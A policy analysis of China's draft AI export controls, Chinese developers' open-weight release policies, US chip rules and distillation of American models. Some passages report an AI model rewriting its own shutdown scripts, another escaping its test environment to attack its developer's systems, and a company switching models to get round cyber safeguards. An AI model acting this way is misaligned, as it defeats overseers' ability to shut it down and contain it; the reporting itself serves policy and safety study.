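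Other entries cover AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The draft would restrict technology that lets an agent break a task into 20 or more steps, choose among at least 200 outside tools or work alongside at least 59 other agents, if it also meets set accuracy levels. It would prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

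The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases are not exempt, but developers can get automatic licences for them, 财新网 reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM's spokesperson described these licences as, roughly, "declare and export", according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). By contrast, existing regulations give the ministry 30 working days to review an application for an ordinary licence.

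Under the draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through APIs, websites, apps and online business software, because the weights stay with the provider. The draft also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but it could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud abroad, where it keeps more control.

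The registration duty is already in force and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that exporters must decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them. The announcement contains no approval step or waiting period.

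For a model that meets one of the tests, the two sets of rules compare as follows.

| What the developer does | Registration duty, in force now | Draft catalogue, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API | None | No licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | None | No licence |
| Publishes new weights | Registers first | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Registers if it licenses the model to a foreign company | Automatic licence possible |
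| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Registers first | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Registers first | Ordinary licence |

The announcement does not mention publication as a reason to register, but an open-source licence permits use abroad, and companies have treated publication as a reason. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and licences for overseas use, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). As ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market.

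Six days is fast, but these are only two companies, and a state-affiliated account chose to publicise them. MiniMax's registration is also a little puzzling, because its M2.5 model has only about a ninth of the parameters set as the threshold in the size test and, by a rough estimate, took about a fiftieth of the training compute set in the compute test. If the company registered a model of similar size, it may have done so because of the ranking test or the rules on agents, or as a precaution.

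The October draft partly settles Cheung and Wang's disagreement with Webster. Like Chen's proposal, it sorts technology into free, restricted and prohibited groups, as Cheung and Wang expected. But Chen wanted a security assessment before developers could publish frontier models, whereas the draft offers them an automatic licence. The draft is also milder than the limits on foreign downloads that MOFCOM reportedly discussed in the summer. 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns. Beijing has therefore chosen a tiered system but has so far put little emphasis on control, though it could change this in the final version.

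### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. It probably doesn't meet the compute test, because its estimated training compute is about a fifth of the threshold. Meeting either test is enough, so K3 would be a restricted model if Moonshot had kept its weights private.

K3 needs no licence because Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot can sell access to the model abroad, and anyone can keep downloading it. But if Moonshot fine-tuned a private version for a bank in Dubai and installed it on the bank's servers, the company would have to register the export under current rules, and would need an ordinary licence once the draft took effect. The bank could avoid the licence by downloading the public weights and hiring someone outside China to fine-tune them.

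Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more immediate case because Moonshot published its weights in early November, when the registration duty was already in force. The model is K3 with further training, so it should also exceed 2 trillion parameters. On a plain reading of the announcement, Moonshot had to register before publishing the weights. 玉渊谭天 named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but it did so before the K3.1 Pro release, so nothing can be inferred from its omission of Moonshot.

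DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its estimated training compute is about a ninth of the size test's threshold. 荣 places it among the world's ten most capable models, and that rank alone would make it restricted. But DeepSeek has published the weights under the MIT licence, so V4-Pro is exempt for the same reason as K3.

Suppose DeepSeek now finishes a successor of the same size. If the model ranks in the top ten, DeepSeek must register before publishing it, and under the final rules would also need an automatic licence. If it ranks eleventh, DeepSeek needs neither, unless the model meets one of the tests for data or agents. The requirements therefore depend heavily on which ranking the ministry uses. A list that counts each version of a model separately could fill up with American systems, while a list with one entry per company would include more Chinese ones. A model can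 also drop out of the top ten without becoming less capable, because a competitor releases something better.

The controls would restrict Alibaba's Qwen4-Max more. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has not published its weights, so the exemption for public technology does not apply. Alibaba can sell access to the model worldwide and could probably get an automatic licence to run it in its own data centres abroad, but it would need an ordinary licence to install the model for a foreign government that wanted to keep its data in its own country.

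For a developer that intends to publish its model's weights, an ordinary licence matters mainly before the release. If MOFCOM refused to let Moonshot supply a new model to a foreign customer in June, and Moonshot published the weights in July, the customer could then download them.

The draft also leaves some doubt about models that companies train abroad. 谢 and 黄 report that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China. A company that trained a model in a foreign data centre and uploaded the weights from there could argue that the weights had never been in China. The ministry could reply that the design and the engineers' knowledge came from China. It also has many other ways to pressure a company based in Beijing.

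### Safety and the protection of technology

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for controlling AI exports. According to 谢 and 黄, its spokesperson said that AI must remain under human control and that attackers could use AI that writes and modifies malicious code against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also warned of the harm if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained such AI. The draft would prohibit its export and restrict AI tools that help people find software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing but had also prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions.

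The tests for large models suit this purpose poorly because training compute, size and rank show how advanced a model is, not what harm it could do. A developer would need a licence for a 2-trillion-parameter model even if it had removed all dangerous biology from the training data, but not for a much smaller model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, unless another entry in the catalogue covered it. Huang's proposal would get both cases right because it is based directly on dangerous abilities.

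The cyber entries depend on what a technology can do, and they could matter more than the size test. GLM-5.3 can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits. If MOFCOM treats a general-purpose model with these abilities as technology for finding vulnerabilities, Z.ai's next model will be restricted whatever its size, though Z.ai could still get an automatic licence to publish it. If MOFCOM treats the model as technology for generating malicious code, Z.ai could not publish it at all. But the entries may cover only specialised hacking tools, in which case neither would affect Z.ai's main models.

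Other parts of the announcement look much more like protection of Chinese technology. The ministries' draft covers AI models alongside solar cell production and the design of advanced chips, and most of the events that require registration are business deals. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say that such updates are needed to prevent an "outflow of core technologies". 央视新闻 reports that MOFCOM also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead over competitors, but it is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a method for attacking a power grid can still work after better methods exist.

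荣 links the draft to Manus, a Chinese startup that makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it was independent again. The registration duty would give MOFCOM earlier notice of a similar deal, because a company would have to register before its technology came under foreign control.

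The draft seems intended to stop foreign competitors from getting Chinese technology for themselves while letting Chinese companies share it with everyone. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give one foreign bank a private copy of a restricted model, but could get an automatic licence to release the same model's weights publicly. This is the wrong way round for safety, because the bank is a known, regulated institution with a reputation to protect, while nobody knows who will download the public weights.

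玉渊谭天 argues that openness helps safety because testing a model costs far less than training one, so government bodies and small research groups can look for dangers in published weights and build tools to deal with them. That is true, but they would find the dangers after the model was already public. Chinese officials could also test models before release at the same low cost, but the draft does not require this.

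Even so, the new rules give the government formal notice before a developer publishes a powerful model, which it previously lacked. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) observes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now "but is making clear that it can". MOFCOM would not need a new legal basis to stop it on safety grounds, because the principles in 商务部's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), the current catalogue, already allow it to prohibit exports to protect national security or human health and safety.

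Under "declare and export", officials may learn of a dangerous model only hours before the rest of the world can download it. To use the notice for safety, MOFCOM would have to replace the automatic licence with a waiting period for the most capable models, and have someone test the weights without guardrails during that time. A month would be enough for a first round of cyber tests like the ones British and American evaluators ran on K3 before its release.

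## How Chinese developers decide which models to publish

As long as Chinese officials do not block releases, companies decide which weights to publish, and most have decided mainly on commercial grounds. In December 2026 two companies added safety conditions. DeepSeek published a policy for all its future models, and MiniMax restricted one new model.

### What a company gains from a free model

Publishing weights is a cheap form of publicity for a little-known company. Few foreign programmers would have paid to try a model from an unfamiliar startup, but trying a free one takes only some time. Moonshot evidently valued the publicity, because its licence for Kimi K2 required the most successful products using the model to display its name but did not require payment.

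Open weights also attract users who would never use a Chinese API, such as a German manufacturer that refuses to send its designs to a server in China. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek gives local control of data as one of its reasons for publishing. These users pay DeepSeek nothing, so it benefits only if some of them later buy something from it or recommend it to others who do.

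Developers mostly sell hosted access to their models, since many customers would rather pay per request than run the chips themselves. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million tokens a customer sends to its new M4 model and $3.10 per million tokens the model generates, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026).

Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut the developer. Suppose it costs $1 to generate a million tokens, and the developer has to charge $1.50 to recover what it spent on training. A host that spent nothing on training can make a profit at $1.20. The developer can protect some of its income by selling access for a few weeks before it publishes, or by running the model more efficiently than anyone else. MiniMax reports that M4 on a Huawei chip handles three times as much work as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's most advanced one. But a host with the same weights and chips could eventually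 catch up.

Companies were trying various ways to make money from open-weight models in December 2025, but it was uncertain whether these methods would last, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. This uncertainty matters less to a company with another source of money. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team dedicated to artificial general intelligence and presents openness as a way to spread the technology. It could afford to act on these aims because its founder's hedge fund paid for its early work. MiniMax, by contrast, has public shareholders to satisfy.

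### Reasons to keep weights back

Alibaba decides which models to publish by size. It kept the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max private, but in early December it published those of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is about a seventieth as large. The small model can attract programmers to the Qwen family, and those who need a more capable model have to pay for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also runs a cloud business, which would lose customers if rival cloud companies could offer Qwen4-Max too.

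Other developers publish their large models but use the licence to restrict the biggest users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is stricter than Kimi K2's because it requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they can host the model. Such a company probably has to negotiate with Z.ai first. The requirement applies to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could otherwise sell GLM-5.3 worldwide, but not to startups. This makes commercial sense, but it is an odd safety measure because a large cloud company is more likely than a small host to keep guardrails on the model and check its customers.

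These commercial reasons have little to do with how dangerous a model is. They could lead Alibaba to keep a harmless flagship model closed if it sells well, or a startup that needs attention to publish a dangerous one.

### DeepSeek's policy step by step

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is a 12-page summary of its internal rules. It covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify, or shut down a model. This includes models copying or improving themselves, seeking power, or resisting changes to their goals.

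DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for the website and API does not cover open release.

In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 gives the example of deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is merely able to deceive people and one that is also inclined to. This distinction matters less for published weights, because users can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning far more easily than they can add an ability it lacks. DeepSeek runs tests without guardrails on every model it plans to publish, but those tests alone do not show how the model would behave after hostile fine-tuning.

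DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API, and places it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, so a model that is mediocre overall could still be in the top tier for biology.

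| Tier | Position in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
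| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. These could include removing dangerous material from the training data, but not running a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

The new ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that release them. This independence helps, but the committee's regular members all work for the company that wants to release the model.

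If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 魏 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*. If it goes ahead, it publishes a model card that lists the risk areas it assessed, summarises the results and gives its reasons for releasing the model. Afterwards it follows public reports and research about the model and accepts feedback.

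程 adds that the licence and terms of use cover all four kinds of harm. It is hard to see how this would work for V4, whose MIT licence permits almost any use. DeepSeek would have to change the licence for later models or rely on terms that bind only customers of its own service.

### A yardstick that moves

DeepSeek assigns a model to a tier by comparing it with competing models, so the tier can change even if the model doesn't. For example, if the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a scale of risk and the closed frontier scores 90, a DeepSeek candidate that scores 65 is L2, and DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 70, the same candidate becomes L1 and needs only the standard assessment.

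A good argument for this rule is that someone who can already download a model scoring 70 gains little from another scoring 65, so holding back DeepSeek's model would prevent little harm. But under the rule, DeepSeek only has to be as careful as its least careful competitor. The rule also rewards waiting, because a company can hold back a problematic L2 candidate until someone else publishes a stronger model, and then release it.

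The upper boundary moves too. If closed models improve from 90 to 100, a candidate at 92 drops from L3 to L2. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in some area, L2 disappears there, and DeepSeek has to treat every candidate as either routine or highly sensitive.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro would probably be L1 in every area, because Concordia AI found its dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models. But V4-Pro often rewrote its shutdown scripts when it ran without guardrails. Whether that behaviour could raise its tier depends on whether DeepSeek compares models by ability or by risk. If the tiers rank ability, as 刘 describes them, the behaviour makes no difference. 程 describes L1 as a lower level of risk, which would allow V4-Pro to move up for loss of control if other open-weight models behaved better. Under either description, the standard assessment might catch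 the problem.

### What the red lines add

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek draws on the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. A red line marks a level of danger that stays the same regardless of what competitors release. Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

The framework's first version, from July 2025, also had yellow lines, which served as early warnings. Developers could release models below the yellow lines as usual. They had to strengthen a model's safeguards and control access to it if it crossed a yellow line, and suspend its development or deployment if it crossed a red one. A developer that used this scheme would treat a model the same way whether or not a rival had just published a stronger one.

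Suppose the red line in the earlier example is at 75. The candidate at 65 passes. A candidate at 80 is also L2, because it is below the closed frontier, but it should fail the red-line analysis. If a rival then publishes a model at 85, the candidate at 80 becomes L1, and DeepSeek no longer has to do that analysis. DeepSeek could close this gap by analysing every model above a fixed score, whatever its tier.

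DeepSeek's risk estimates could also help. According to 程, they include the severity and likelihood of each harm, how uncertain the estimate is and why, the risk the release adds by itself, and its cumulative contribution. The cumulative figure could reveal when a series of releases is dangerous even though each adds little risk, but only if DeepSeek counts other companies' models as well as its own.

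ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert opinion instead of fixed numbers and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Some discretion is sensible, because tests go out of date quickly and a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could itself be dangerous. But DeepSeek's experts can decide that a small margin is enough for an L3 model, and outsiders will not be able to check their reasoning.

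The choice of tests and reference models can also determine the tier when scores are close. If DeepSeek stated the tier for each area in the model card, along with the reference models and their scores, its decisions would be much easier to check, and attackers would gain little.

### MiniMax's two versions of M4

MiniMax launched M4 as a hosted service on the day DeepSeek published its policy, and promised to release the weights within weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Before releasing them, MiniMax wants to finish its own safety evaluations and have outside testers finish theirs. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, about twelve times as many as M2.5.

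MiniMax had reason to be careful with M4. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the model found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It also broke modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken before. In some tests, it combined several flaws to escape its closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened.

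MiniMax therefore reduced some of the cybersecurity abilities in the public version of M4. It will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved research institutions in China. It has been stricter with MIM, an internal model that breaks ciphers, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). MIM solved 55 previously unsolved problems in a public code-breaking challenge, though it did not break mainstream standards such as AES and RSA. MiniMax published the attack code but does not offer MIM's weights or an API. Qualified researchers have to apply for access.

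Withholding a dangerous ability from a public model can make it safer while keeping most of its value, but only if users cannot restore the ability. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them to make M4. If it left a cybersecurity specialist out of the public version, an attacker might need a lot of data and computing power to replace it. But if it only trained the finished model to refuse to help with cyberattacks or to perform badly at them, a little fine-tuning might bring the ability back. Outside testers could check how easily the ability returns by fine-tuning the version planned for release on examples of attacks and measuring how fast its scores rise. They should do this before MiniMax publishes the weights, while the company can still change them.

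MiniMax may have motives besides safety. China's draft export catalogue would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code, and limiting a Cyber edition to Chinese institutions would be consistent with that rule.

### Policies at other Chinese companies

At the end of 2025, critics pointed out that none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had a framework with Concordia AI, but it was not one of the main commercial developers. DeepSeek has now published a safety policy, which ChinaTechNews describes as China's first on frontier risks written specifically for open weights.

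There is little evidence about other companies. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" announced new restrictions to curb misuse, but does not describe them. They could range from a full release policy to a few lines in the terms of service. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before it published GLM-5.3, which shows some caution about that model but does not commit the company to anything for the next one.

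Z.ai also failed to keep an earlier promise. Under its former name, Zhipu, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after the Paris summit, Z.ai had still not published one.

### When a policy costs money

Liu cautions that we don't yet know whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, that wouldn't show that it would keep such a promise, because it could still sell access to the model and might earn more without competition from other hosts. Alibaba's handling of Qwen4-Max suggests that keeping a flagship model closed can be good business.

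A decision that clearly lost money would be more convincing. For example, DeepSeek might delay both the hosted service and the weights while a rival launched a competing model, or remove an ability that customers would pay for, such as advanced bug-finding. According to 刘, Anthropic has accepted a cost of this kind by postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, which gives its competitors two months.

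DeepSeek could also publish how many models its committee has considered, delayed and rejected. If the committee has approved every model, readers could not tell from these counts alone whether all the models were safe or the committee was unwilling to reject any. An outside evaluator with access to the internal records could.

Release dates will provide some evidence even if DeepSeek publishes nothing more. If DeepSeek held back an L2 model for three months and then published it a week after a rival released a stronger one, it would have fully complied with its policy, but the public would have been protected only until the rival's release.

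## Controls on chips and on copying from American models

A government that cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model weights can try to limit the company's access to chips and to models it could copy from. American companies design most advanced AI chips and own the strongest models to copy from. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had made its models' reasoning much harder to copy, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Both measures could delay the next Chinese model, but neither requires its developer to test it before publishing it.

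### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The United States has tried once to control weights directly. According to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights produced in a foreign data centre came under American law if the data centre used controlled American chips. In principle, this could have covered a Chinese company that trained a very large model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

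But the company could have avoided the rule by publishing the weights, because the rule did not cover published weights. Its conditions for approved foreign data centres also did not apply to "intentional publication". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too. Restricting a closed model is pointless when foreigners can download a better one. A strong Chinese open-weight release could therefore free weaker closed American models from control while remaining exempt itself.

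Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, in a new rule on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed model weights from the control list without adding another control on them. The department can still send a letter to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June.

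### How a shortage of chips delays a model

Moonshot needed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K3, by the rough estimate used earlier for the EU threshold. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the main training run would take the following times.

| H100s available | Time to train a model like K3 |
|---|---|
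| 20,000 | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 8 weeks |
| 5,000 | 16 weeks |
| 760 | 2 years |

Losing half of 10,000 chips would therefore delay the main run by about two months. The total delay could be longer, because developers also need chips for experiments beforehand, further training afterwards and answering customers' requests. A company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas before it commits to a design. It could also keep to its schedule by training a smaller, less capable model.

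### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, American export controls restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but not renting them chips located in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department concluded that providing computing power remotely was not an export. Chinese developers have relied on the gap to train their largest models.

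The new rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

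A Chinese company limited to 760 H100s would need two years to train K3, but those chips could hold more than 30 copies of the finished model in memory. The threshold therefore hinders training much more than running models. A company could rent fewer chips than the threshold at each of several sites. This would help with experiments but less with one large training run, because the chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly. The rule also counts data centres together if they are linked to work as a unit.

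Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works best on owners who want to buy more American chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts many American-owned customers from this requirement.

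The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. This is unusually direct evidence that chip controls could slow a leading Chinese developer, though the rule allows licences and may not cut off access completely.

Doubling the time between releases would increase the maximum capability lag, but by less than double. If Moonshot released a model every six months, and each one matched a closed model that was four months old, its lag would grow from four months to ten before the next release. If it released a model only once a year, and each one still started four months behind, the lag would grow to 16 months. Other Chinese developers would shorten these intervals by releasing models in between, unless the rule slowed them too.

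The United States has loosened some chip controls while moving to tighten others. In January 2026 the department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. A Chinese company might therefore lose access to rented chips in Malaysia but get permission to buy others for use at home. Congress may tighten the controls further in its annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still weighing stricter chip controls.

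### What weakens chip controls

Chinese developers can partly make up for a lack of chips with better methods, such as mixture of experts, which reduces the computing power needed to train and run a model. But American companies can adopt the same methods. If a new technique halves the computing power everyone needs, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage. Chip controls can therefore keep Chinese models behind American ones without preventing the Chinese models from becoming dangerous.

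Huawei's chips are a weaker substitute for now, but the new rule gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy them and adapt their software to them. If Huawei improves its chips and can make enough of them, American controls will have less effect on later models.

Companies can also evade the controls. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences. This loophole appeared after the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), told exporters in guidance dated 31 May that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Companies could also smuggle chips, but tens of thousands of them are hard to hide, and someone has to install them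 in a working data centre.

A shortage of chips may also make developers more willing to publish their models' weights. A company that cannot serve all its users gives up less income by letting other hosts serve them. If chip controls left Alibaba unable to run Qwen4-Max for foreign customers, it would have less reason to keep the weights private. The controls could thus reduce the number of powerful Chinese models but increase the share that have public weights.

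### What one model can learn from another

The most useful output of a stronger model for distillation is its step-by-step reasoning, because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the answer. American companies usually hide or summarise this reasoning.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. A developer with little data on a skill, such as using software tools, can improve its model quickly by copying good examples. But the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to make these attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A stronger model can help by grading the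 attempts, but copying its answers does not replace this stage. Copied answers sometimes make a model worse, and finding out which ones help is itself a research problem.

Copying a model's abilities may not copy its safety behaviour. Someone copying a model's programming skill sends it programming tasks, so the answers contain few refusals, and the copier can delete them. The copy also lacks the provider's filters, which stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning ability helps with nearly every task, including harmful ones.

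Anthropic concludes that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models. However, the developer of a distilled model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and users can remove trained refusals from any open-weight model. Distillation is dangerous mainly because it makes capable open-weight models available sooner.

### The allegations and the evidence

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release in early 2025. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. MiniMax accounted for over 13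 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
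| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are calculated as if both companies were active throughout the three months. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It accused MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold access to American models in order to collect such transcripts.

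These totals overstate how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, but says only that Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already copied.

Anthropic identified MiniMax from technical details of the requests and the servers behind them, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the evidence comes largely from its own records.

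The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies have their own sources of intelligence, though they may also have relied on the American companies' records.

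Ten days later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The warning does not address the factual charge. Lambert partly defends the practice on the grounds that American researchers also train models on the outputs of models they do not own, and that nobody has taken action against smaller developers for it. Fraudulent accounts are harder to defend, as is sending customers' data to another company without telling them.

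The allegation about Z.ai matters most for safety. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, the company built hacking exercises from public databases of software flaws and used American models to solve them. It first tried Claude Fable 5, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards interfered. Its staff judged that the safeguards were weaker on another American company's leading model and on the older Claude Opus 4.6, so it switched to those, using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. If this is right, weak safeguards on a closed American model helped to produce the most cyber-capable open-weight model of its time.

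### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In February, Lambert did not think that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results, although he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for the later stages of training, where Olmo 3, an American open model that he worked on, used a dataset of 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

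The September figures weaken Lambert's conclusion. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, although many of the exchanges probably repeated the same text, as they do in long programming tasks. DeepSeek's exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times the number he had dismissed. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, because more copied answers do not remove the need for it.

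Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This shows that copying can work, but not how much it improved the Chinese models, whose developers also had their own data and methods. To measure that, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied material.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

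Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Companies may still be able to collect Claude's final answers.

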